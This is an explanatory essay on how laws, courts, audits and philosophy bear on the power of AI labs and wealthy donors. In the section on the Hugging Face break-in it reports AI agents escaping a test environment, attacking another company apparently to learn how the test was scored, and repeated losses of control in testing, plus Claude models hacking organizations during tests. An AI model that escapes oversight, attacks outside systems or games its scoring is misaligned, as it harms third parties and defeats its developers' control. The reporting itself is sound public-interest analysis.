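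The public will learn less than officials do. California's *SB 53* (2025) exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the state must publish yearly summaries, but without naming companies, according to the law firm ZwillGen. An earlier draft of the bill would have required outside audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement.

The American fines are tiny next to the labs' revenue. Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May, or about $1 million every 11 minutes. At that rate, the European maximum of 3 percent would be $1.4 billion, or 11 days' revenue. The actual maximum would be lower for now, because the Commission must use the previous financial year's revenue and Anthropic has grown very fast.

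A lab that expected to gain $100 million by releasing a model a week early would not change its plans to avoid a $1 million fine. A small fine can still matter if it brings bad publicity or gives shareholders grounds to sue.

### Whether Congress will override the states

Federal preemption of state AI laws would remove much of this system, but Congress has not passed it. The Senate rejected a ban on such laws in July 2025, and supporters later failed to add preemption to that year's defense bill.

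In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also threatened in the order to withhold federal broadband money from some states. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and New York opened registration for the RAISE Act in November 2026. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, so a preemption law will need their support as well as the president's signature.

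One national standard would have advantages. A lab trains a model once for the whole country, so 50 sets of rules could cost a great deal without a proportionate gain in safety. California accepted this argument within its own borders, since SB 53 bars cities and counties from passing their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier AI. But Congress might override state laws and replace them with little, leaving the labs with hardly any American law written for catastrophic risks.

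### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has told California that it learned it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face informed it days later. The testing organization METR found in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

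At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked into three organizations during cybersecurity tests. Foo (2026) reported for Reuters that Anthropic and a second company, which had its own incident, both told the European Commission before they told the public.

California's new incident-reporting rule may not have covered the Hugging Face attack. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control that causes death or injury, but nobody was hurt in the attack. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that a break-in at another company didn't meet that standard.

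California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. He alleges that the company tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, missed earlier signs of escape and misled the public about its safeguards. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Such orders could affect OpenAI far more than an SB 53 fine.

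During California Attorney General Bonta's investigation, OpenAI had already admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. But Bonta complains that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The lawsuit lets the state ask a judge to order fuller answers.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that every major lab had identified the same problem and that California appeared to be singling out his company. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and would keep sharing information with the attorney general. METR's report supports part of his answer. But publishing what happened in one attack does not explain the other 80 or so incidents, and the court has not yet decided whether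 Bonta's allegations are true.

California has used public nuisance law against powerful companies before, but the process was slow. Santa Clara County sued makers of lead paint in 2000, and other cities and counties joined it. They won a judgment of $1.15 billion in 2014, but an appeals court narrowed it, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. If the OpenAI case also took 19 years, the technology at issue would be long out of date by the time it ended. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner if the state asks for one and shows that the danger is urgent.

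Other states have fewer facts to work with. A coalition of attorneys general demanded more information from OpenAI, but the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says the company "released" the experimental model, which OpenAI was still testing. In Europe, the outcome of the case may depend on whether the model had been released or was still being tested.

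### What the European Commission can compel

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, about two weeks after the break-in. By August 26 it had asked more than 30 AI companies about safety, security and how they train their models, Borak (2026) reported for MLex. OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

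The European Commission could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's request for comment on the planned investigations.

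The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models not yet on the market. Lawmakers and legal experts told MLex (2026) that the law may therefore not cover the danger these incidents revealed. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The Commission could also argue that an agent attacking a real company over the internet is being tested in real-world conditions, which the exemption does not cover. OpenAI and Anthropic can answer that they never intended to test anything outside the laboratory. If the companies win on this point, the EU could not investigate a dangerous model that escaped from a test in San Francisco and hacked a Paris hospital, though it could investigate a harmless chatbot on sale in Paris.

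Stix and colleagues had warned about a similar gap in the rules for models that companies use only internally. They reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed laws in the United States and the EU and found that most used "deploy" in a way that could cover internal use. A regulator could try to stretch some existing laws to cover it, but SB 53 avoids that ambiguity by naming internal use directly.

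The EU also needs staff to use its legal powers. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before enforcement began, Agence Europe reported. The EU then planned to add 38 people to monitor companies, and its officials can interview company employees during investigations, according to Fortune (2026). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* also describes an advisory panel of 60 independent experts. The team is large enough to read documents but small for checking the work of several companies that each employ thousands of people.

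By early December, regulators had obtained information and filed one lawsuit, but no court or regulator had fined either lab over the break-ins or ordered it to change how it tests models. Five months is too short to call that a failure when the laws are this new. But Hugging Face, not a regulator, alerted OpenAI, and much of what officials know came from the companies.

### Laws that address power itself

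A lab could obey every safety law and still dominate its customers or spend heavily on elections. Other laws are supposed to limit that kind of power.

Competition law has the strongest tools, because courts can block mergers and break up companies, but American judges use them cautiously. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. A year later he ordered the company to share some data with rivals but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. A monopoly case against any one AI lab would be even harder to win because the labs compete closely with each other.

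Partnerships can also fall outside merger rules. In 2025 Britain's competition regulator decided it could not review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft influenced the company without controlling it. Marciniak considers competition law necessary but not enough, and recommends that authorities also make it easier for customers to move their data and work between providers. Easier switching would help the owner of the translation business more than a lawsuit that ended after she had gone bankrupt.

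Wealth taxes would reduce the fortunes that pay for political influence, but few countries have them. Twelve members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, taxed net wealth in 1990, but only four did in 2017. The United States has no federal wealth tax, and in November Californians made a state wealth tax harder to pass.

Whistleblower laws are meant to reduce secrecy. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish covered employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, and those employees can sue over retaliation, according to the law firm Steptoe. But the act covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. It protects them when they report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not when they talk to journalists, one of whom revealed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements in 2024.

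American campaign finance law is the weakest of these, because Congress cannot fix its main defect with a new law. In 2010 the Supreme Court extended to corporations the freedom to spend independently on elections that *Buckley v. Valeo* had given individuals. A lower court then struck down limits on donations to groups that only spend independently, which led to super PACs. Congress could pass a wealth tax and see whether it survives in court, but capping Musk's donations to America PAC would require either the courts to reverse themselves or a constitutional amendment, which 38 states would have to ratify.

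Governments can still require disclosure and help candidates who have no rich donors. New York City adds $8 in public money for each dollar of a small donation from a resident, up to a limit. Zohran Mamdani used the program in his 2025 campaign for mayor and won, even though billionaires funded super PACs against him. However, public funding does not reduce what opponents may spend.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

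Officials may also abuse their power over AI companies. For example, China requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so its safety reviews also serve as political censorship. The American government's conflict with Anthropic is harder to judge, because each side accused the other of making a decision it had no right to make.

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Claude became the first frontier model on the military's classified networks, under terms that included Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow any lawful use. He gave Dario Amodei until February 27 to agree.

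Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in emergencies, to compel Anthropic's cooperation. His other threat was to label the company a supply chain risk, a measure meant mainly for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was essential to national security and the second that Anthropic was a danger to it.

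After Amodei refused, Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. OpenAI announced its own agreement that night. The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces used Claude in strikes on Iran that began the next day.

In March, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the order and the label, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, which would violate the First Amendment. But in April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered Anthropic's challenge.

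The Pentagon's best argument is that military decisions belong to the president, whom voters choose, and to Congress, which writes the laws on surveillance and weapons. If a supplier can forbid a lawful operation, an unelected chief executive such as Amodei has a veto over national defense. The department also said it had no interest in using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons without human involvement.

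Amodei answered that the law has not kept up with AI. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and an AI model could combine them into a profile of almost anyone. Any supplier may also decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. After the refusal, the Pentagon was still free to buy from another company, and it did so within hours.

The dispute is hard to reconcile with the claim that the labs have become more powerful than the American state. Losing a $200 million contract would have hurt Anthropic very little. The supply chain label was much more dangerous, because Hegseth said no military contractor could do any business with the company. Amazon and Google, which supply its computing power, are both military contractors. Anthropic argued that the law applied only to work on military contracts, but if Hegseth was right, one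 official could have cut the company off from the computers it runs on.

The government also depended on Anthropic, since it needed six months to replace Claude. Competition weakened the company's position because a rival was ready to take the work. If a single lab had been years ahead of the others, its refusal would have been much closer to a veto.

Under Pettit's theory, the worry applies to both sides. Until a judge stopped him, Hegseth could interfere in the business of a company that displeased him. Amodei and his colleagues decided for themselves which military uses to allow, and could have decided differently. Congress could settle the matter by banning mass surveillance with AI and setting rules for autonomous weapons. Such a law would bind the Pentagon whichever lab it hired, and no lab would have to set the limits itself.

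### Checks on both companies and governments

Davidson and his co-authors recommend giving several independent parties access to the best models, which would check both executives and officials. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose a broader change. They would treat some AI systems as a fourth center of power, alongside people, the state and companies, and divide authority so that each can check the others. They draw on federalism and the separation of powers but have not tested the design. Treating AI this way could also make it easier for a company to blame its model, although they stress that they are not giving AI legal personhood.

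Dividing authority has worked at least twice in recent disputes. State attorneys general made OpenAI change its restructuring, and a federal judge restrained the president and the Pentagon. Neither needed permission from other parts of government. But divided authorities can be slow and leave gaps, as they did after the Hugging Face break-in.

There is stronger evidence for independent audits, if someone other than the audited company picks and pays the auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues, describes an experiment with 473 of these plants. The researchers assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of plants, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors were 80%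 less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then polluted less.

AI auditors may not improve as much, because judging whether a model will deceive its makers is much harder than measuring smoke. But if Illinois's labs choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor who wants to be hired again will have the same incentive to be lenient.

Public evaluators avoid that conflict of interest. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested several labs' models before release, though it depends on the labs' cooperation. The European Commission says the EU plans its own capacity for outside evaluation in 2027. The AI Act would let the EU insist on access. A public evaluator could still come under political pressure, but it would be harder to silence if it had to report to the legislature as well as to ministers and publish any findings that would not help an attacker.

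Governments' own use of AI needs auditors too, but America's are a weak check on the president because he can easily dismiss them. In one evening in January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse inside federal agencies. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

Stix and colleagues propose that labs tell selected government agencies what their internal models can do, perhaps in return for energy and better security. This would reduce the labs' secrecy, but an agency that supplies a lab with energy and security may be reluctant to expose the lab's mistakes. Stix and colleagues also propose two oversight bodies inside each company, which would help careful managers but could not overrule managers who were determined to go ahead.

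Public computing capacity would let researchers test companies' claims without the companies' help. Marciniak warns that free cloud credits from large firms can steer universities toward research that suits those firms' products. Switzerland has shown that public institutions can build a useful alternative. In September 2025 two federal universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, a language model trained on a public machine, along with its weights, code and a full account of its training data. Apertus was well behind the best commercial models, so it could help researchers study how models work, but not abilities found only in the most advanced systems.

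California has not yet built its version, a public computing cluster called CalCompute. SB 53 provides for a group to design it, but only if the state pays for the work. The group's report is due by January 1, 2027, after which the group dissolves. Lawmakers would then have to fund the cluster's construction.

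## How to weigh gifts against power

Even where courts and auditors do their jobs, some private power remains unchecked, and people have to decide how far a donor's good works make up for it. Philosophers disagree about whether good works can make up for it at all.

Suppose a billionaire spends $50 million on a political campaign that persuades Congress to add $500 million to its malaria programs. If the money did as much good per dollar as GiveWell expects from its grant for nets in Congo, it would prevent about 120,000 deaths. But nobody elected the billionaire, and citizens who wanted the $500 million spent on something else could not afford a campaign of their own.

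### Adding up benefits and harms

People who judge power only by its results would probably approve of the malaria campaign. Richard Arneson leans toward this view in *Two Liberal Egalitarian Perspectives on Wealth and Power* (2022). He thinks institutions should produce as much well-being as possible, with extra weight on gains for people who are badly off. On this view, unequal power is a "don't care" in itself, but its results matter a great deal, and Arneson thinks monarchies and dictatorships have generally had terrible ones. He would want to end the influence of the rich where it blocks help for the poor.

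The same method can compare a very large gift with the danger from the donor's power. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a founder gives $100 billion and that her power over an AI company adds a small chance of a disaster costing $30 trillion, roughly a year's output of the American economy. The expected loss is that added chance multiplied by $30 trillion.

| Added chance of disaster | Expected loss | Net result if the whole gift arrives | Net result if half of it arrives |
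|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $150 billion | −$50 billion | −$100 billion |
| 0.33% | $100 billion | 0 | −$50 billion |
| 0.2% | $60 billion | +$40 billion | −$10 billion |
| 0.1% | $30 billion | +$70 billion | +$20 billion |

If the probability of the danger is 0.5%, it outweighs the gift. Lowering that probability by just 0.3 percentage points, to 0.2%, reverses the judgment, unless the founder keeps only half of her promise.

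Nobody can estimate such a chance that precisely, because there are no past cases to count. Existing estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 run from far below the break-even point to far above it. They also cover the whole world, while the table uses the risk that one founder adds compared with whoever would otherwise run her company. That added risk could even be negative if her replacement would be more reckless. Someone who dislikes the founder can therefore pick 0.5% and an admirer can pick 0.2%, without either being able to prove the other wrong.

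The dollar values are uncertain too. A dollar spent on bed nets may do ten times as much good as a dollar lost by an average American, which would raise the break-even chance to 3.3%. But the permanent loss of self-government has no market price, and $30 trillion may be far too low an estimate.

Defenders of this method can reply that a risk exists whether or not anyone estimates it. They can also work backward from the table and ask whether the added risk is below one in 300. Some people will feel able to answer that even if they couldn't defend an exact figure.

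The deeper objection is that adding up results would justify a dictator who governed well. Arneson could answer that dictators seldom keep governing well, so in practice the results count against them. That is true, but the case against dictatorship then depends on a prediction about how dictators will govern, and many people think they would have a complaint against even a very good one.

### Equal standing that gifts cannot buy

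Rawls ranked the basic liberties, including an equal say in politics, above prosperity. He held that a society must not give some citizens less of a say in order to make everyone richer. On this view, the malaria campaign treats other citizens unfairly, however many lives it saves.

Arneson contrasts Rawls's view with his own by imagining a country, Norway*, whose government makes little effort to keep wealth out of politics but has eliminated poverty and provides health care and pensions. Arneson finds Norway* tolerably just. It would still fall short of Rawls's principles, because richer citizens have a better chance of influencing the laws.

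In *Wealth, Power, and Equality* (2025), the philosopher Adam Lovett takes the idea of equal standing further. He argues that wealth is itself power over others, because a rich person can pay people to do what he wants. Banning political donations would leave that power in place, so Lovett concludes that only complete equality of wealth would solve the problem.

Lovett imagines a doctor who develops the only cure for a patient's fatal illness and offers it to her only if she becomes his servant. The doctor has not made the patient worse off, since she would have died without him, but he now has her in his power. Pettit's theory focuses on the power to make people's lives worse. If Lovett is right, the power to help people or withhold help can also subordinate them, so a large charitable fund gives its donor some power over everyone who hopes for a grant.

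Under Lovett's argument, donors still have a reason to give, because giving money away reduces their power. But the gift does not excuse the power they keep. A founder who gives away 80% of a $20 billion fortune still has $4 billion, along with any votes she has kept.

The main objection is that strict priority for equal standing can demand too much. Arneson points out that one more police officer would always protect somebody's liberties a little better. If liberties came first without exception, a government would have to keep hiring officers before it spent anything on the poor. Lovett's version also implies that destroying a billionaire's money could be worthwhile even if nobody else received it. He accepts this, arguing that other people would benefit by being less subject to the billionaire's power.

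Arneson suggests a more moderate version that combines ideas from Rawls and the philosopher Niko Kolodny. Equal liberties remain the most important part of justice, but a society may sometimes give up a little of them for other gains. Kolodny finds power over others much less objectionable if people can easily escape it, or if it is regulated by a government that everyone has an equal chance to influence. This version is easier to accept, but because it allows some political equality to be traded for other benefits, its supporters have to say how much equality a given benefit is worth.

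### Unequal power under conditions

David Estlund, in *Political Quality* (2000), accepts unequal political influence if it gives everyone more input than they would have under equality and the gap does not become too large. He reasons that wider debate tends to produce better decisions. An audience learns more when one side of a debate speaks for 60 minutes and the other for 50 than when each speaks for two. Nobody wants a country to decide every question by coin toss, even though that would make everyone's influence perfectly equal.

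Estlund imagines a city of 200,000 voters. At first each voter can put $5 into election campaigns, for a total of $1 million. The government then sells vouchers worth $50 each to a campaign, at a price that rises with each purchase, from $50 for the first to about $469 for the fifth. The extra revenue pays for a free voucher for everyone who does not buy any.

If 5% of voters bought between one and five vouchers each, the free vouchers would be worth about $14. The least any voter could contribute would rise from $5 to $19, while the biggest spenders would contribute $255. Those spenders would have about 13 times as much input as most of their neighbors, but everyone would have nearly four times as much as before. Campaigns would receive $5.1 million in all.

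American campaign finance does not meet Estlund's conditions. Elon Musk's $445 million was 4.45 million times the size of a $100 donation, and it did not provide other citizens with any money to spend. Estlund would probably object to the malaria campaign on the same grounds, but he might accept it if the billionaire had to help pay for other citizens to be heard.

Critics can object that Estlund never says how much inequality is too much. He admits he cannot tell whether his vouchers would improve decisions overall. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that campaign advertising was so repetitive that voters would lose little information if it were limited. Estlund replies that repetition helps people learn, and that limiting the major candidates in 1996 to what Ralph Nader could spend would have lost a great deal of information.

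The missing threshold is a weakness, but legislatures set many limits that nobody can derive exactly, such as speed limits. Conditions are also more practical than expected losses, because outsiders can check whether someone has met them. Estlund wrote about political spending, but similar conditions could apply to control of a company. For example, a founder might keep a large share of the votes if her control expired after ten years and independent directors could dismiss her for breaking the company's safety rules.

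### Whether the gift needs the power

Unlike most large gifts, the malaria campaign saved lives through unequal political influence, so nobody could have the benefit without the influence.

Suppose two founders each own $100 billion of shares and control their companies. One gives her shares to charities and hands her votes to independent trustees. The other also gives her shares to charities but keeps control through a special class of stock, as Anthropic's founders could. The charities receive the same amount either way, so the second founder's $100 billion shouldn't count in favor of her control, which has to be justified on other grounds.

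Her best argument is that she needs control to keep the company safe. Without it, investors might press for faster releases, or a buyer might scrap the safeguards. This is a serious argument, but she has to show that her control is better than the best alternative, which may not be control by ordinary shareholders.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of the $30 trillion disaster is 0.4% if shareholders control the company, 0.3% if the founder does and 0.2% if independent trustees do. The founder's control would then reduce the expected loss by $30 billion compared with the shareholders' control, but increase it by $30 billion compared with the trustees'. Nobody could defend the exact percentages, but people only need to rank the three options, which is easier.

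The founder might still rank first. Trustees can be timid or poorly informed, and they may depend on managers for information. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, which is some evidence that founders can protect a safeguard under pressure, though no outsider could make the same leaders keep their promise to stop training. A founder who claims that safety depends on her should be able to name decisions that trustees would have got wrong.

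The financial panic of 1907 shows both the value of private power and its limits. J. P. Morgan locked a group of financiers in his New York library until they agreed to rescue failing institutions. Many people thanked him publicly, according to the Stone Center (2024), which studies inequality. But the rescue also made people suspicious of how much a few bankers controlled, and in 1912 Congress set up a committee to investigate.

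Morgan's power had done real good, but he died in March 1913 and could not have handled the next panic. That December, Congress created the Federal Reserve, a central bank that could lend in a crisis. The Federal Reserve failed to prevent thousands of bank failures in the early 1930s, so a public replacement does not guarantee safety either. But Congress could reform the Federal Reserve after it failed, an option it did not have with Morgan.

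### Giving as evidence of character

A gift may also be evidence of how the donor will use power. Bayes' rule is a method for working out how much evidence should change a belief. Here, the change depends on how much more often trustworthy people make such gifts than untrustworthy people do.

If 100 of 200 rich donors would use their power fairly even when doing so badly hurts their own interests, and the other 100 would not, then without further evidence the chance that any one of them is trustworthy is 50%. If 90 of the trustworthy donors and 60 of the untrustworthy ones sign a revocable pledge to give their money away, 90 of the 150 signers are trustworthy, so a signature raises the chance to 60%. The increase is small because a revocable pledge commits donors to little, so many untrustworthy ones will sign it.

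A binding transfer is harder to fake. If 60 of the trustworthy donors and 15 of the untrustworthy ones make one, the chance that such a donor is trustworthy rises to 60 in 75, or 80%. If all 75 had signed the pledge first, the chance would still be 80%.

Failing to give is evidence too. Of the 125 donors who make no binding transfer, only 40 (32%) are trustworthy. That figure does not apply to donors whose shares are still in a lockup.

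These percentages are invented, but *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness* (Gambetta and Przepiorka, 2014) reports real ones from an experiment with 215 Oxford students. Each student first divided £8 with a stranger, keeping either £4.50 or £7. Later, another player could entrust money to the student, who could return a fair share or keep most of it. Of the students who had made the generous split, 80% returned a fair share, compared with 28% of the others.

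By those figures, about 47% of the trustworthy students had been generous, compared with 8% of the untrustworthy ones. Generosity was about six times as common among the trustworthy students, which makes it stronger evidence than the invented binding transfer.

However, most of these students did not know when they divided the £8 that their choice would matter later. Gambetta and Przepiorka told another group in advance, and 11% of that group were generous and then pocketed the money, compared with 3% of the others. Only ten students in the whole experiment did this, so the figures are uncertain, but they fit the common suspicion that some people give to win trust they will later abuse.

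Billionaires always know that the public is watching, so a founder's private giving before she was rich or famous may reveal more about her than a pledge made just before her company sells shares. Even that evidence is limited, because the students in the experiment showed only that they would be fair with a few pounds, not with power over a company.

### Whether good deeds excuse later bad ones

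Some critics suspect that giving makes donors behave worse because they feel they have earned the right to, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. For a time, the evidence seemed to support this. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies of 7,397 people and found a modest effect of 0.31 standard deviations. If that were right, a random person who had just done something good would behave worse than a random person who had not about 59% of the time, instead of the 50% expected if there were no effect.

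Attempts to replicate the effect have had mixed results. In one of the best-known studies, people who wrote about themselves using words such as "generous" gave less to charity afterward. FORRT's *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners*, an entry in a catalog of replications, records that later attempts failed, including one with 940 people. Another early experiment found that people who had rejected sexist statements were then more willing to say that a job suited a man. Donnelly's *Moral Licensing* (2024) reports that a large project reproduced that result, but with a smaller effect.

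Journals are also more likely to publish studies that find an effect. *Licensing via Credentials* reports that correcting for this reduced the average to 0.18 by one method and to slightly below zero by another.

*Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025), the newest review, suggests that an audience may matter. It combined 115 experiments involving 21,770 people. After correcting for publication bias, it found no effect when nobody was watching the participants, but an effect of 0.51 when somebody clearly was. Perhaps people who have shown others that they are good feel safe behaving a little worse.

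Public donors have an audience, but the larger figure comes from only 546 people, and its plausible range runs from zero to 0.79. The experiments also mostly tested small acts, often minutes apart, and did not cover what billionaires do after giving away a fortune. This evidence is too weak to justify assuming that a gift will corrupt the donor.

There is better reason to worry about philanthropy's effect on observers. Rotella and colleagues cite research showing that observers judge someone less harshly once that person has a good reputation. Journalists and regulators can guard against this by asking how they would judge the same conduct from someone who had given nothing.

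### Questions for judging a donor or lab

Many disputes about a donor can be settled without choosing a moral theory or guessing the chance of a catastrophe. It helps to take the questions in this order, leaving the hardest until last:

1. How much has the donor irrevocably given, and what good will it do?
2. What can the donor do to other people that nobody could stop?
3. Would the good survive if the donor gave up that power?
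4. If the donor says the power is useful in itself, could someone more accountable hold it?
5. How has the donor responded to attempts to limit it?
6. Does any remaining benefit really depend on unequal power, and is it worth the price?

Mara, an invented founder, owns $40 billion of shares in an AI lab. She has pledged to give away $30 billion and has transferred $4 billion of it to a vaccine charity. Special shares give her 60% of the lab's votes. She has also given $80 million to a super PAC that opposes legislators who want independent audits of AI labs.

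The $4 billion she has already given counts in full. She has promised another $26 billion, and if people expect half of it to arrive, her giving is worth about $17 billion.

Mara can dismiss any director, and nobody can remove her. Her power over customers is smaller, since the hospitals that use her lab's model could switch to another within a week. No law limits her election spending.

The vaccine charity owns its $4 billion and would keep it even if she gave up her votes. She deserves credit for the vaccines, but they don't entitle her to control the company.

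Mara says investors would rush unsafe models to market, and she once delayed a profitable release for three months over their objections. The delay is evidence in her favor, but trustees with the power to dismiss her could have ordered it too. It therefore supports keeping control away from investors more than it supports leaving control with her.

Mara's binding gift might have raised the chance that she is trustworthy to 80%. Suppose that 10% of trustworthy founders would pay for a campaign against audits, because they think audits are useless, and 40% of untrustworthy founders would. Out of 100 founders like Mara, 80 are trustworthy and 20 are not, and eight from each group would pay for the campaign. Paying for it therefore lowers the chance that she is trustworthy back to 50%.

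None of the good Mara has done depends on her votes or her super PAC. Arneson, Rawls and Estlund could therefore all welcome her gift and still want trustees to take over her votes. They would disagree with one another if she instead spent the $80 million on a campaign for a larger public vaccine budget. Arneson would want to know how many lives the campaign saved, Rawls would object to her outsized influence, and Estlund would ask whether anyone else had gained a greater say.
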